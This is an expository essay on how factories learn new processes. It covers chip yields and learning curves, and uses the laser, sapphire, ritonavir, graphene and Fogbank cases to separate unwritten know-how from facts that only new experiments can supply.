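# Unwritten human know-how and facts that only new experiments can supply in manufacturing

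## How a factory learns to make a new product

A production ramp is the period in which a new product or plant goes from its first working units to full volume at acceptable quality and cost. When development ends and the ramp begins, the design exists and a laboratory has made the product at least a few times, yet a factory that starts making it in quantity usually produces a lot of scrap. In *Learning and Process Improvement during Production Ramp-Up* (2001), Terwiesch and Bohn attribute this to the process still being "ill understood". Firms start production anyway, because waiting for full understanding would mean missing the market in industries where a product sells for a year or so and its price falls throughout.

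After a model change, a car plant's production ramp typically takes 20 to 30 weeks, according to Colledani and colleagues. The ramp for a new generation of computer chips can take years. Chip makers also measure their failures closely, which makes a chip a good product to follow.

### From the laboratory to the factory

A chip factory, or "fab", makes many identical chips side by side on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. It builds the chips up in layers. For each layer, machines lay down a film, print a pattern on it with light, etch away the unwanted parts and polish the surface flat. The laboratory gives the fab a recipe for every step, which lists all the machine settings and materials.

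The people who write the recipe work in easier conditions than the people who must run it. In *The Copy-Exactly Ramp-Up Strategy*, Terwiesch and Xu (2004) describe how the recipe is developed by highly trained staff using small batches and very good equipment, then run by an ordinary workforce in large volumes on machines that often cannot hold its tolerances. The change in scale alone causes problems, since a chemist who goes from ten grams of a substance to ten kilograms cannot simply multiply every quantity by a thousand.

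Tolerances matter because each step has a process window, the range of settings that works. In an invented example, a film comes out right if the furnace is between 890 and 910 degrees, and the recipe calls for 900. A laboratory furnace that strays five degrees from that setting stays inside the window, but a factory furnace that strays fifteen will spoil some wafers even though everybody has followed the recipe. Real windows are harder to map, since the right temperature for one step may depend on how thick a film came out three steps earlier. They have also tended to shrink as chip features got smaller.

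Intel's response, from about 1991, was a policy called "copy exactly". The company equips the factory with the same machines it used in development and freezes the recipe until yields are high, even if better machines become available. Terwiesch and Xu compare the ramp to learning the piano. Practice makes a player fluent in one piece, and switching to a harder piece sounds bad at first, even if it is worthwhile. In a fab, a slight change of recipe can make millions of dollars' worth of improvements obsolete. Hatch and Mowery, in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), found that firms that duplicated their development equipment in the factory were better at introducing new processes. Part of what the developers had learned applied only where they had learned it, and was lost when the process moved to another building.

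### Yield

Yield is the share of units started that come out working. A chip factory loses some whole wafers to breakage or a skipped step. Not every chip on the surviving wafers works, and in the simplest case a short formula gives the share that does.

Suppose that any defect, such as a speck of dust, kills the chip it lands on, and that defects fall at random with an average density of D per square centimetre. A chip of area A then collects A·D defects on average. The Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of independent random events, gives the chance that a chip collects none:

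Y = exp(−A·D)

A 1 cm² chip yields 61% at 0.5 defects per cm² and 90% at 0.1. Chip area matters as much as defect density. At the same two densities, a 4 cm² chip yields 14% and 67%.

Leachman (2014) points out in the lecture notes *Yield Modeling and Analysis* that, under this formula, the defect densities of different layers add up, so their yields multiply. If a chip has 30 layers that contribute equally to that density of 0.5, each layer alone yields 98.3%, but all thirty together yield 61%. Density also lets engineers compare products of different sizes, which is one reason to use it to track a process. Tom's Hardware's *Intel 14A defect density is dropping faster than the company expected* uses this measure to report on Intel's next process.

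The formula has limits. Real defects cluster, and when several land on one chip, fewer land on its neighbours, so the formula predicts too low a yield for large chips. Other losses follow a pattern. For instance, films are often uneven near the rim of a wafer, and whole rows of chips fail there. A common fix is to multiply the formula by the share of chips that escape these patterned losses. The correction is substantial. Leachman and C. Neil Berglund surveyed fabs at five companies in 2002 and 2003 and split the losses of eleven products into a random background and losses with a pattern in space or time. The patterned losses were larger in eight of the eleven products.

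### Run, look, change, run again

Engineers combine the test results of many wafers into one map and look for patterns in where the chips fail, which can be clues to the cause. Leachman lists patterns such as a bad rim, a bull's-eye, doughnuts, and a checkerboard that matches the area the printing machine exposes in one shot. Next, the engineers look for what the bad wafers have in common, such as the same machine or an unusually long wait between two steps. Then they take failed chips apart to look for the physical damage.

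All this yields only a suspected cause, and confirming it takes an experiment. Bohn and Lapré (2011), in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, describe experimentation as a repeated cycle of planning a trial, setting it up, running it and analysing the result. Running the trial takes the most time. A full trial lasts one cycle time, which is the time a unit takes to go through the whole process. At two days per layer, a chip with 30 layers has a cycle time of 60 days, so an engineer who needed each result before planning the next trial would complete six full trials a year.

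Bohn and Lapré work through an example in which something in layer 10 is making the finished chips slow, and the engineers have a possible remedy. They take an ordinary batch of 24 wafers that has already passed layer 9, which saves 18 days, treat 14 wafers the new way and 10 the old way, and send the batch down the line. The results arrive 42 days later, plus a few days for set-up and testing. They are also imprecise, because every wafer carries accidental variation from all the other layers. If the engineers could measure the effect straight after layer 10, they would have a more precise result within days. But to do that, they must already understand the fault well enough to know what to measure, and be confident that the remedy will not upset a later step.

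Fabs push urgent trial batches to the front of every queue, which roughly halves the wait, though Bohn and Lapré still put the delay at more than a month. They also run trials side by side, perhaps 50 at a time. When a process is new, everything on the line is an experiment. The share of experiments later drops to a quota, such as 5%, and then to zero near the end of the product's life. The quota exists because trials use capacity that could make chips for sale. But trials also help raise yields, which sometimes start well below 50% in new processes, and each percentage point gained is worth millions of dollars a month.

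Solving one problem tends to expose another. One company in the survey said, "We work on the problems that we can see." Leachman notes that many of the losses fabs discover late in a ramp were there from the first day, hidden by larger ones.

The survey also shows that scrap declines slowly. Leachman and Berglund adjusted the figures to a standard chip of half a square centimetre and followed three generations of technology from the 1990s, with nominal feature sizes of 350, 250 and 180 nanometres. At 350 nanometres the firms cut their remaining yield loss by an average of 4.4% a month, which halves it in about fifteen months. At 180 nanometres the average was 6.5%, which halves it in about ten, and individual products ranged from 2.1% to 12%. Despite the faster learning, the time from the first wafer at any of the firms until one of them had losses down to 50% grew from 16 months to 24 across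 those generations, because the newer processes started from worse yields. The time to get losses down to 20% fell from 55 months at 350 nanometres to 36 at 180.

Those figures are more than twenty years old, but chipmakers still go through ramps. Intel began volume production on a process called 18A in the second half of 2025. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, has said that 18A yields were quite bad when he took the job, according to the Chinese technology site 快科技, in *英特尔CEO确认* (2026). In July 2026, Shilov's *Intel 18A wafer-to-wafer yield issues fixed, report claims* (2026) relayed a report that Intel had fixed a problem with yields varying between wafers. By November the yield was 70%, according to Shilov's *Intel 18A yields hit 70% as company signs Microsoft as EMIB customer* (2026). Tan did not specify whether he meant chips that pass basic tests, chips that also meet their performance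 targets, or chips fit for sale. The figure is also hard to interpret without a chip size. By the simple formula, a 70% yield implies 0.36 defects per cm² on a chip of 1 cm², and twice that on a chip half as large.

### The learning curve

Aircraft makers noticed that a product gets cheaper to make as they make more of it. In 1936 Theodore Wright, director of engineering at Curtiss-Wright, plotted the cost of aircraft against their number in the production sequence, and the graphs looked like straight lines on logarithmic scales. In symbols, the labour for the Nth plane is a·N^(−b), where a is the labour for the first plane and b sets how fast the labour falls. In the familiar version, from Hirschmann's *Profit from the Learning Curve* (1964), the eighth plane takes 80% of the labour of the fourth, and the hundredth takes 80% of the labour of the fiftieth, which makes b about 0.32.

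The economist Kenneth Arrow brought the idea into economic growth theory in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). He was struck by Wright's regularity, with b at one third. But according to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow also concluded that people learn by solving new problems, not by repeating old ones. The meaning of the curve was therefore in doubt almost from the start.

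Production of the B-17 bomber shows how hard it can be to tell why a factory becomes more efficient. Mishina (1999), in *Learning by New Experiences*, studied wartime records from Boeing's plant in Seattle. Airframes delivered in September 1941 took an average of 142,837 hours of direct labour each. By August 1944 the figure was 15,316. On a standard fit, hours per airframe fell by about 28% with each doubling of the total built. The workers may have got quicker with practice, or the engineers may have made the plane easier to assemble. Scale may also have helped, since deliveries rose from five planes in the first month to 362 in the busiest, and a larger plant can divide its labour more finely. Total output and monthly output rose together for most of the period, so statistics alone can hardly separate these explanations.

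Thompson (2012) notes in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that Wright was careful not to call his result a learning curve. BCG, whose consultants later sold the idea to managers, called the effect beyond question in *The Experience Curve—Reviewed (Part II)* but said its mechanism was "still to be adequately explained". Lapré (2011), in *Inside the Learning Curve*, diagrams the traditional view with experience on the left, better cost and quality on the right, and the words "something happens" between them. The rate of improvement also varies. Across more than a hundred studies, the cost after a doubling of output ranged from 55% to 108% of the earlier cost, so in some cases it rose.

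In chipmaking, Hatch and Mowery found that the yield curve is the product of deliberate engineering work, not a by-product of volume. But the curve would look the same whether the engineers were teaching operators what colleagues elsewhere can already do or finding out things that nobody knows. Researchers have had to study particular plants to tell which.

### Two things a factory might lack

A welder may hear from the arc that a weld is going wrong and slow their hand in time to save the joint, but be unable to say what changed in the sound. This is tacit knowledge, know-how that its holder cannot, or currently does not, put into words. It comes in several kinds.

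If the same welder gets an alloy that nobody has ever welded, neither the welder nor anyone else knows whether the joint will crack as it cools. Somebody has to weld a few pieces and look, unless a metallurgist can work out the answer from what is already known.

People in manufacturing tend to file both unwritten know-how and facts that only new experiments can supply under "process knowledge". Both appear on a yield chart as falling scrap, so the chart alone doesn't show how much of a production ramp goes to each. That split affects what artificial intelligence could do for a plan that needs new factories, since a lack of either could slow the plan down. An AI system might learn to judge a weld by its sound from enough recordings, without new experiments. To learn how a new alloy behaves, it would need test pieces and the time they take, or a calculation good enough to replace them.

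## Know-how that people have but have not written down

Know-how is what people can do or judge but have not written down, whether or not they could put it into words. For example, an operator may tell every newcomer to let a certain pump warm up for ten minutes, though this isn't in any manual. That tip is know-how but not tacit knowledge, because the operator puts it into words.

The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, who started from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". Thornton (2013), in *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms*, quotes Polanyi's example of a face. People can pick out a familiar face from a million others, but they usually can't say how.

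Polanyi explains this in terms of attention. Someone who recognises a friend relies on the eyes, the nose and the set of the mouth while attending to the whole face. According to Polanyi, people can describe what they are attending to, but are unsure or unaware of what they are relying on. If they turn their full attention to one of those things, it loses the meaning it had as part of the whole. Similarly, skilled typists slow down when they think about the keys.

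Polanyi's best-known example is riding a bicycle, and here he did write down a rule. A rider who starts to tip over at an angle α while travelling at speed v has to steer into a curve on that side, with a radius r that follows

r ∝ v²/α

At twice the speed, a cyclist must steer a curve four times as wide to correct the same lean. Nobody can ride by calculating this, although a robot with fast enough reactions might. So a description of a skill can be correct and still not help anyone learn it.

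### Relational, somatic and collective

"Tacit" knowledge can mean knowledge that people cannot put into words, which was Polanyi's subject, or knowledge that is only unspoken, which is the dictionary sense. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2010) tries to resolve this ambiguity by sorting tacit knowledge according to what stops people from making it explicit.

Relational tacit knowledge goes unspoken because of the relationship between people. For example, one may be keeping a secret or may not realise what the other needs to hear. Somatic tacit knowledge is in the body and brain, like knowing how to balance on a bicycle. Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a society, and people acquire it by living among others who have it. In a passage that the blog Knowledge Problem (2010) quotes, Collins points out that riding a bicycle in traffic takes collective knowledge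 as well as balance. He also gives the example of the rule against walking too close to strangers in the street. What counts as too close depends on the circumstances, and a rule for recognising the circumstances would need further rules.

Most jobs involve all of these at once. A welder's steady hand is somatic, knowing how rough a joint can look before a customer will object is at least partly collective, and a trick the previous welder never mentioned is relational. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, Collins argues that people could in principle spell out relational and somatic knowledge, but that nobody can foresee how to spell out collective knowledge. In *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge*, Stephen Turner rejects the collective category, arguing that it confuses a claim about logic with a factual claim about groups. The dispute matters less in a factory than in philosophy, because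 on either view a newcomer learns local standards by spending time with people who apply them.

### Why people leave it unwritten

People can't put some of their know-how into words. An experienced worker can tell when a bolt is tight enough or a surface smooth enough, but no description will give a beginner the same feel. A machine may still be able to learn the skill, because a system that learns from demonstrations doesn't need the expert to explain it.

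In other cases, know-how is unwritten because nobody has paid to have it written down. Collins describes an old warehouseman who cannot list where everything is but walks straight to the right shelf when someone shows him a broken part. The firm could replace what he knows with numbered racks and a catalogue, but it would have to pay somebody to make the catalogue. If the warehouseman is reliable, it may be cheaper to leave things as they are.

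People also keep know-how secret. Collins quotes an account of Japanese pottery in which an apprentice who asks the master a question is told only that he should have been watching. In industry and research, the motive is often competition. Georgescu and Narayanamurti note in *Can AI Make Scientific Breakthroughs?* that know-how gives companies and academic groups an edge, so they have little reason to share it.

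Finally, people may not know that a detail of how they work matters. A technician who happened to do a step the right way the first time, and never had a reason to change, won't think to mention it. A milder version, which Collins calls "mismatched salience", is common in teaching, when an expert leaves out a step because it seems too obvious to say.

In all but the first of these cases, people could write the know-how down in ordinary language. The firm could pay for the catalogue, and the potter could answer the question. It might take a research project to uncover the technician's lucky habit, but a sentence would then be enough to describe it.

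### The laser

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got much beyond half that pressure. Physicists called it the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric". The laser needs an electric current to spread evenly through the gas, but at such pressures the current tends to jump through in an arc. The Canadians prevented this by using pulses too short for an arc to form. The equipment was ordinary and cost between £500 and £2,000, and anyone who had built the simpler version once could build another in a few days.

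For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. None of them had managed it from written sources alone, even with preprints and internal reports, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from one with a working laser, through visits, phone calls or people who moved between them.

A large, heavy capacitor feeds the laser's top electrode, and a person working from a circuit diagram would naturally stand it on the bench. As Collins explains in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021), the lead is then too long, and its inductance, the tendency of a conductor to resist sudden changes in current, is too high for the laser to work. People who had visited a successful laboratory built a metal frame that held the capacitor right next to the electrode. One physicist, Bob Harrison, already knew that the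 leads had to be "short", but the leads he considered short were still too long. Once physicists understood this part of the circuit, they could specify a length of eight inches or less.

Before that, some builders had copied the short leads without knowing why. Thornton doubts that this unrecognised dependence counts as knowledge at all, because the builders were copying a design and not responding to the length of the wire.

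Another laboratory found it impossible to machine its electrodes as precisely as it thought necessary. Its source had supplied equations for their curved shape and given the impression that the machining had to be very precise. But a second British group had roughly filed the shape from templates, and an American group had used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both methods worked well. Collins estimates that a conversation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

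People could have written down more about how to build a TEA laser than they did, but those who wrote the articles weren't trying very hard. One member of the Canadian laboratory said that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Some laboratories would answer a visitor's questions but volunteer nothing. A later article did give scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory set out to build a laser from it, but first phoned its authors to check the tolerances. Collins originally compared learning to build the laser to learning a language. He now classes much of what the builders passed on as relational knowledge, meaning that people could have told it to each other if they had wanted to or had realised that they needed to.

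The inventors also did not fully understand the device. One researcher had four conflicting theories of how it worked, so a visitor could not have learned the right one by watching.

### The sapphire

Collins's other well-known case is a measurement. When something sets a crystal vibrating, its quality factor, or Q, expresses how slowly the vibration dies away. If the crystal vibrates f times a second, and the vibration takes τ seconds to shrink to 37% of its original size, then

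Q = π·f·τ

The samples vibrated about 40,000 times a second, so a Q of 10⁸ means τ is about 13 minutes. Physicists wanted a material with a very high Q for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, and sapphire looked like the best candidate. A team at Moscow State University had been reporting values up to 4 × 10⁸ for about twenty years. Groups at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow tried to match them, but until the summer of 1999 nobody outside Moscow had got above about 5 × 10⁷.

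To measure Q, an experimenter hangs the crystal from a loop of thread in a vacuum chamber, sets it vibrating with an electric field and uses a laser to track how quickly the vibration fades. Any energy that leaks into the thread, the clamp or the remaining air makes the vibration fade sooner, so the reading is too low. Very little can make it too high. A group with a low reading therefore can't easily tell whether it has a poor crystal or poor technique, and some Western scientists suspected that the Russians simply had special crystals.

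*Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins 2000) follows the Glasgow group's attempts to measure a high Q in sapphire. In 1998 some of its members spent a week in Moscow, and then a Russian physicist, whom Collins calls Checkhov, spent a week in Glasgow. Neither visit produced a high reading. Checkhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the group worked on it for three weeks, trying twenty different suspensions. Their best result was about 2 × 10⁷. When they wrote to him, he checked the notebooks in Moscow and found that the piece was not as good as he had said. They still trusted him, largely because they had watched him work. He returned in the summer of 1999 with another crystal, and after a week with about 90 hours in the laboratory, they measured a Q above 10⁸.

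A lot of what the Glasgow group learned from Checkhov would fit on a page. He used fine silk thread where they had used steel piano wire. He hung the crystal on a very short loop, which reduced the chance that the thread would vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. For exploratory runs he used a poorer vacuum, which halved the two-and-a-half-hour pumping time and left more time for trials. The thread also needed a little grease, a tip the Russians had published with pork fat as the example. Checkhov sometimes greased the thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that the results depended on whose ear they used, so their notebook recorded a switch from one colleague's grease back to another's.

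The right amount of grease was much harder to write down. Too much makes the crystal wobble, and too little makes the thread stick and slip. One of the Glasgow experimenters judged the amount by looking at the band of grease on the crystal, but could only say that there was a feel for it.

The group said the main thing they had learned was patience. They used to accept a value if several runs in a morning agreed, but Checkhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days before he believed it. Collins suggests that scientific papers could convey some of this with little effort by reporting how many runs a result took at first and how many it takes now. Researchers who knew to expect 165 failures, a figure from his illustration, would not give up after twenty.

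Glasgow got a similar result from American-grown sapphire, so the Russian crystals were not the explanation. A member of the group later repeated the measurement at Stanford with no Russian present. Contact with Moscow was not strictly necessary either, because an Australian group briefly reported an independent replication in July 1999. But that group had taken about twenty years, while Glasgow needed only about one year from its first visit.

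### The baker and the machine

In the laser and sapphire cases, one person passed know-how to another, but factories often want to pass it to a machine. The standard example comes from *The Knowledge-Creating Company* (1995) by the management scholars Ikujiro Nonaka and Hirotaka Takeuchi. In the mid-1980s, engineers at Matsushita, the Japanese electronics company, were developing a home bread-making machine, but it kneaded badly, and the loaves had overcooked crusts and were nearly raw inside. Comparing X-rays of the machine's dough with X-rays of a professional baker's dough didn't help. A software developer, Ikuko Tanaka, then trained with the head baker of an Osaka hotel known for its bread and noticed that he stretched the dough in a distinctive way. After a year of trial and error, she and the engineers reproduced the stretch by adding ribs to the inside of the machine.

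Nonaka and Takeuchi present the bread-making machine as a case of tacit knowledge made explicit. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this claim by making bread with and without a machine and comparing what had to be done each time. Collins objects that the machine reproduces one of the baker's movements but not the baker's skill. He accepts that a machine can do much of what a master baker does, but people still have to judge whether a loaf is good enough, which takes collective knowledge. A baker would also know what to do differently for a wedding or for a customer who likes a dark crust.

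The objection is valid but limited, since the machine did make bread. A manufacturer mostly wants acceptable output, and the few people who set the specification can define "acceptable". The year of trial and error is perhaps more interesting. The baker knew how to stretch dough by hand, but he could not have told the engineers what shape of rib would stretch it in a metal tub, because he had never needed to know.

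### What it costs to write things down

In *"Sticky Information" and the Locus of Problem Solving*, von Hippel (1994) disputes economists' long-held view that information is nearly free to pass on. Arrow, for example, wrote that the cost of transmitting it is "frequently very low". Von Hippel defines the stickiness of a piece of information as the extra spending needed to move it to a particular place in a form that a particular person can use. The same fact can be sticky for one person and not for another, because a recipient who lacks the background needs more help.

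Information can also be sticky, or hard to transfer, because there is so much of it. Von Hippel quotes a scientist on why a gravitational-wave detector is hard to copy. The crucial detail might be how somebody glued on the sensors, and the builder may forget to say that the technician always weighs them down with a copy of the journal *Physical Review*. Each such detail is easy to pass on, but nobody knows beforehand which ones matter, so a complete account would have to include everything.

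The best figures von Hippel gives come from David Teece's 1977 study of 26 projects that moved a technology from one country to another. Teece counted the cost of passing on and absorbing know-how about such things as manufacturing procedures and quality control, leaving out whatever was already in the equipment, blueprints and specifications. The cost of this know-how averaged 19% of a project's total cost and ranged from 2% to 59%.

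The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000) that most so-called tacit knowledge could be written down, but isn't because the benefit doesn't justify the cost. If they are right, firms should write down more when they gain more from doing so. Von Hippel expects the same, because making information easier to transfer is more worthwhile when people need to transfer it often. A chipmaker that plans to run a process in five factories has more reason to document it than a chipmaker with only one factory.

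Followers of Polanyi can reply that written instructions only work for a reader who already knows how to interpret them. Harrison had the instruction about short leads and still got it wrong. The figure "eight inches" fixed that problem, but he needed to know a good deal about electronics to use it, and any explanation of the electronics would have relied on other knowledge. At least for relational knowledge, Collins sensibly holds that people can make any single piece explicit but never all of it at once, because no writer can foresee everything that every reader will lack.

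The economists seem to be mostly right that factory skills are merely costly to codify, since the next crew needs only enough instruction to produce good parts, not a complete account of the skill. But von Hippel's definition counts every obstacle as a cost, including a worker's inability to explain, so calling a skill costly to codify is not very informative without an estimate of the cost. Firms can also avoid writing some of it down. Intel's policy of copying its development line exactly should carry over many details that nobody has thought to list, much as physicists who copied a working laser reproduced its short leads without knowing why they mattered.

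### "Process knowledge"

Much of the recent discussion of know-how in manufacturing uses the term "process knowledge", which the writer Dan Wang has helped to popularise. In *How Technology Grows (a restatement of definite optimism)*, Wang divides technology into tools, explicit instructions and process knowledge, which is hard to write down. He also calls it tacit knowledge, know-how and technical experience. He points out that someone who has never cooked won't produce a great dish, even with a well-equipped kitchen and a very detailed recipe. He worries that this knowledge is lost when factories close.

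The worry is reasonable, but Wang's examples involve different kinds of knowledge. The cook's touch is at least partly a bodily skill. Wang also mentions Japan's Ise shrine, which caretakers have torn down and rebuilt every twenty years for about 1,200 years so that the builders' skills survive. Part of his explanation is that writing down every instruction would be too difficult, which sounds more like the warehouseman's catalogue than like Polanyi's bicycle. For chip factories, he lists how to store wafers, how to enter a clean room and how much electric current to use at different stages. The first two could fit on a posted notice. The current belongs in the recipe, where an engineer at a plant that already runs the process can look it up. For a new process, even experienced engineers may not know the right current until someone runs wafers at several currents and measures the results.

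## Facts about a process that nobody has yet

Engineers who lack a number they need will spoil wafers whether another plant could supply it or nobody has it yet, so the two cases are hard to tell apart from inside a factory.

### The full-access test

The full-access test for any fact that an engineer lacks uses an imaginary inspector who has unlimited time and whom everyone must help and answer honestly. The inspector can watch people work, read every notebook and email, and measure anything in any working plant, but may not change a setting or make anything new. The first question is whether the inspector would find the fact. If not, the second is whether somebody could compute it from what the inspector does find.

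If the inspector would find the answer, it already exists in a person's knowledge or skill, a record or a working plant. Such answers include all unwritten know-how, from the potter's secrets to the skill of a welder who can demonstrate it but not explain it. They also include many cases of unrecognised dependence, where a working process relies on something that nobody knows matters. One example is the TEA laser's short leads, which an inspector could have measured with a ruler on every working laser.

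If the inspector would not find the answer but somebody could compute it, the answer is an undrawn consequence of known facts. In an invented example, a factory bolts an aluminium panel one metre long to a steel frame and sends both through a drying oven 60 degrees hotter than the room. The bolt holes leave 0.5 mm of play. Aluminium grows by about 23 millionths of its length per degree and steel by about 12, so the panel outgrows the frame by

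(23 − 12) × 10⁻⁶ × 60 × 1,000 mm = 0.66 mm

and buckles. The drawings give the play, a handbook gives the two rates, and the oven has a thermometer, but nobody has done the sum. It is easy to mistake an undrawn consequence for a discovery, because the factory may well learn of it from a ruined batch. The batch was unnecessary, though. A pencil would have done.

An undiscovered fact is one that no person, record or working plant holds and that nobody can in practice compute from what they do hold, so somebody has to run an experiment to get it. Nobody can solve the equations for a whole furnace, or list every impurity in it to put into them. The definition needs the words "in practice" because a physicist could argue that known laws already fix how every material behaves, which might leave no undiscovered facts at all. What people can compute also changes as methods and computers improve,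 so any answer about whether a fact can be computed needs a date. It also needs a standard of accuracy, and a reasonable one is that a prediction counts if it is good enough for a sensible engineer to skip the trial.

Some facts don't exist yet because they depend on a change that nobody has made. If a plant plans to switch to a cheaper plastic in three years but hasn't chosen which one, its engineers can't find out today which oven temperature will suit it. They could test every plastic now on the market and still miss one that a supplier brings out next year. Each change to a process can add new unknowns like this, which is another reason for Intel to freeze its recipe during a ramp.

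### Ritonavir

Molecules of the same substance can often pack into different crystal forms, called polymorphs. These are chemically identical, but one may dissolve less easily than another, which can make a medicine useless.

Abbott Laboratories began selling ritonavir, an HIV drug, in 1996. Its chemists knew of only one crystal form, now called form 1. The body can't absorb solid ritonavir, so Abbott filled its capsules with a solution of the drug in ethanol and water, nearly as concentrated as form 1's solubility allowed. In the summer of 1998 a more stable and less soluble crystal form, form 2, appeared. The solution contained more ritonavir than form 2's solubility allowed, so the drug crystallised out. All the finished products then failed their dissolution tests, according to *Influence of Solvent Selection on the Crystallizability and Polymorphic Selectivity*. Abbott temporarily withdrew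 the capsules and had to reformulate the drug.

It could not go back to form 1, because the plants that had been making form 1 could now crystallise only form 2 (*Molecular, Solid-State and Surface Structures of the Conformational Polymorphic Forms of Ritonavir*). The usual explanation is that tiny crystals of a new form get into the air and the equipment and act as seeds, so later batches crystallise in the same form. Bučar, Lancaster and Bernstein (2015), in *Disappearing Polymorphs Revisited*, estimate that a particle too small to see could contain billions of such seeds. The explanation is partly an inference, because nobody had directly observed the seeding when Bernstein first reviewed the subject in 1995.

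In 1996, as far as anyone can tell, no laboratory or drug plant in the world had any form 2 of ritonavir, and nobody knew it could exist. Nor could anyone have computed it, because methods for predicting crystal structures were still immature and ritonavir is a large, flexible molecule, which makes the calculation harder.

With current methods it would not be. Iuzzolino, Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the ritonavir crisis by revisiting the polymorph landscape*, ran a modern prediction on ritonavir. Their software generates possible packings and estimates the free energy of each one. The lower the free energy, the more stable the crystal. A structure matching form 2 came out lowest at room temperature, 1.62 kilojoules per mole below form 1, and no other candidate came close to either. By a textbook formula, a free-energy gap of ΔG makes the less stable form more soluble by a factor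 of

exp(ΔG / RT)

where R is the gas constant and T the absolute temperature. At room temperature RT is about 2.5 kilojoules per mole, so the predicted gap gives a factor of 1.9. Experiments put the real gap at 2 to 3 kilojoules per mole, which gives a factor between 2.2 and 3.3. Abbott's nearly saturated solution had no room for a loss of that size, so even the lower, predicted figure would have been a serious warning.

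For a company in Abbott's position today, then, the existence of such a crystal would be an undrawn consequence. The date of its first appearance in the plant would still be an undiscovered fact because, as Iuzzolino and colleagues acknowledge, chemists are poor at modelling how crystals start to form. The search also covered only crystals whose repeating unit has one independent molecule, so it would have missed ritonavir's form 3, which has four. Form 2 requires the molecule to take an unfavourable shape, and the researchers note that a program might discard such a structure early in the search. They knew to keep it because form 2 had already been discovered.

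An undiscovered fact may be easy to discover. A later screen of about 2,000 crystallisation experiments produced form 2, although the chemists weren't trying to make it. In *Crystal size, shape, and conformational changes drive both the disappearance and reappearance*, Sacchi, Wright and colleagues (2024) made it easily by grinding ritonavir in a ball mill, and could recover form 1 the same way. Either set of experiments would surely have cost much less than the $250 million that the episode is thought to have cost. But chemists have to stop looking at some point, and Bučar and colleagues warn that new forms can appear long after a careful screen.

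They also describe how Glaxo's process for making the ulcer drug ranitidine began to produce a new crystal form. Glaxo had been scaling up the process for nearly four years when a batch made on 15 April 1980 failed an infrared check because it contained the new form. The next four batches contained more and more of it, and after that the same process no longer gave the old form. This time the change was welcome, because the new form was easier to filter and dry, and Glaxo patented it. Years later a competitor followed the original patent, got the new form, and argued in court that Glaxo had never made the old one. The competitor's lawyer compared believing in invisible seed crystals to believing in Santa Claus. But two chemists at Oxford made the drug from scratch by the original patent and got the old form three times.

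So the original recipe was correct, but it worked reliably only in places free of the new crystal. No inspector could have found this dependence before April 1980, because nobody had ever seen the crystal or had any reason to note that the plant was free of it.

### Graphene and oxygen

Graphene is a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Since 2009 researchers have grown it by heating copper to about 1,000°C in hydrogen and adding methane. The methane breaks up on the hot metal and leaves carbon behind, which forms small grains that grow until they join. The method became popular, but the results were hard to reproduce.

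Amontree, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducible graphene synthesis by oxygen-free chemical vapour deposition*, identified traces of oxygen as the main hidden cause. They built a reactor with leak-checked fittings and with purifiers that cut oxygen and similar impurities to below 100 parts per trillion. Research-grade gases commonly contain parts per million, at least ten thousand times as much. They then added measured amounts of oxygen. With hydrogen present, as in most laboratories, graphene covered the copper completely in 12 minutes when no oxygen was added. Oxygen at a pressure of one microtorr, about a billionth of atmospheric pressure, slowed the growth roughly fivefold. At four microtorr, the graphene never completely covered the copper because the oxygen was etching it away. James Hone, whose laboratory at Columbia did much of the work, explains in ASME's *Minute Contamination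 Can Wreck Graphene Production* that oxygen "chews things up" at the edges of the growing grains and leaves pinholes.

To test whether keeping oxygen out made the process repeatable, the team ran one recipe 12 times and, nine months later, ran it eight more times. Across all 20 runs, the number and size of the grains had a standard deviation of only about 13% of the mean. A reactor of a different design elsewhere gave closely matching results. Two of the lead researchers told Columbia Engineering that they had made thousands of samples over four years.

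A graphene recipe typically lists temperatures, gas flows and times, but not oxygen. Oxygen can enter through leaks, come in with the gases or cling to the reactor walls, and the amount drifts. Two people could therefore follow the same recipe and get different graphene. Talking for longer would not help them much if neither had measured the oxygen. The Glasgow physicists working with sapphire, by contrast, could learn from a visitor who already got high readings.

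Graphene is a less clear-cut example than ritonavir because part of the answer was already in print. Amontree and colleagues credit work from 2013 and 2014 with showing that graphene can grow without hydrogen if oxygen is completely absent, and that a few parts per million of oxygen can etch it. An inspector in 2017 would have found those papers, but also others in which oxygen seemed to help, including a 2016 paper on very fast growth with a continuous oxygen supply. After reading them all, the inspector might have guessed that stray oxygen explained the poor reproducibility, but could hardly have computed how much it slowed growth under ordinary conditions.

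The team also found that traces of oxygen leave a film of disordered carbon on the graphene, which makes the graphene a worse conductor. They describe this link as entirely new and can't yet explain the mechanism. Of the findings here, it is the most likely to have been unknown to anyone before the experiments. "Oxygen affects graphene" covers several facts, some discovered a decade before others, so the full-access test gives a clear answer only to a specific question.

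### Fogbank

Manufacturers can also lose facts they have known for years. Fogbank is the code name of a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. The government made it in the 1980s, then stopped and dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains the warheads, needed more Fogbank to refurbish old ones. According to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditors, the agency had kept few records of the process, and almost everyone with expertise in it had retired or left. The agency considered a substitute but rejected it because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier refurbishment, the agency had warned that such assumptions are often wrong.

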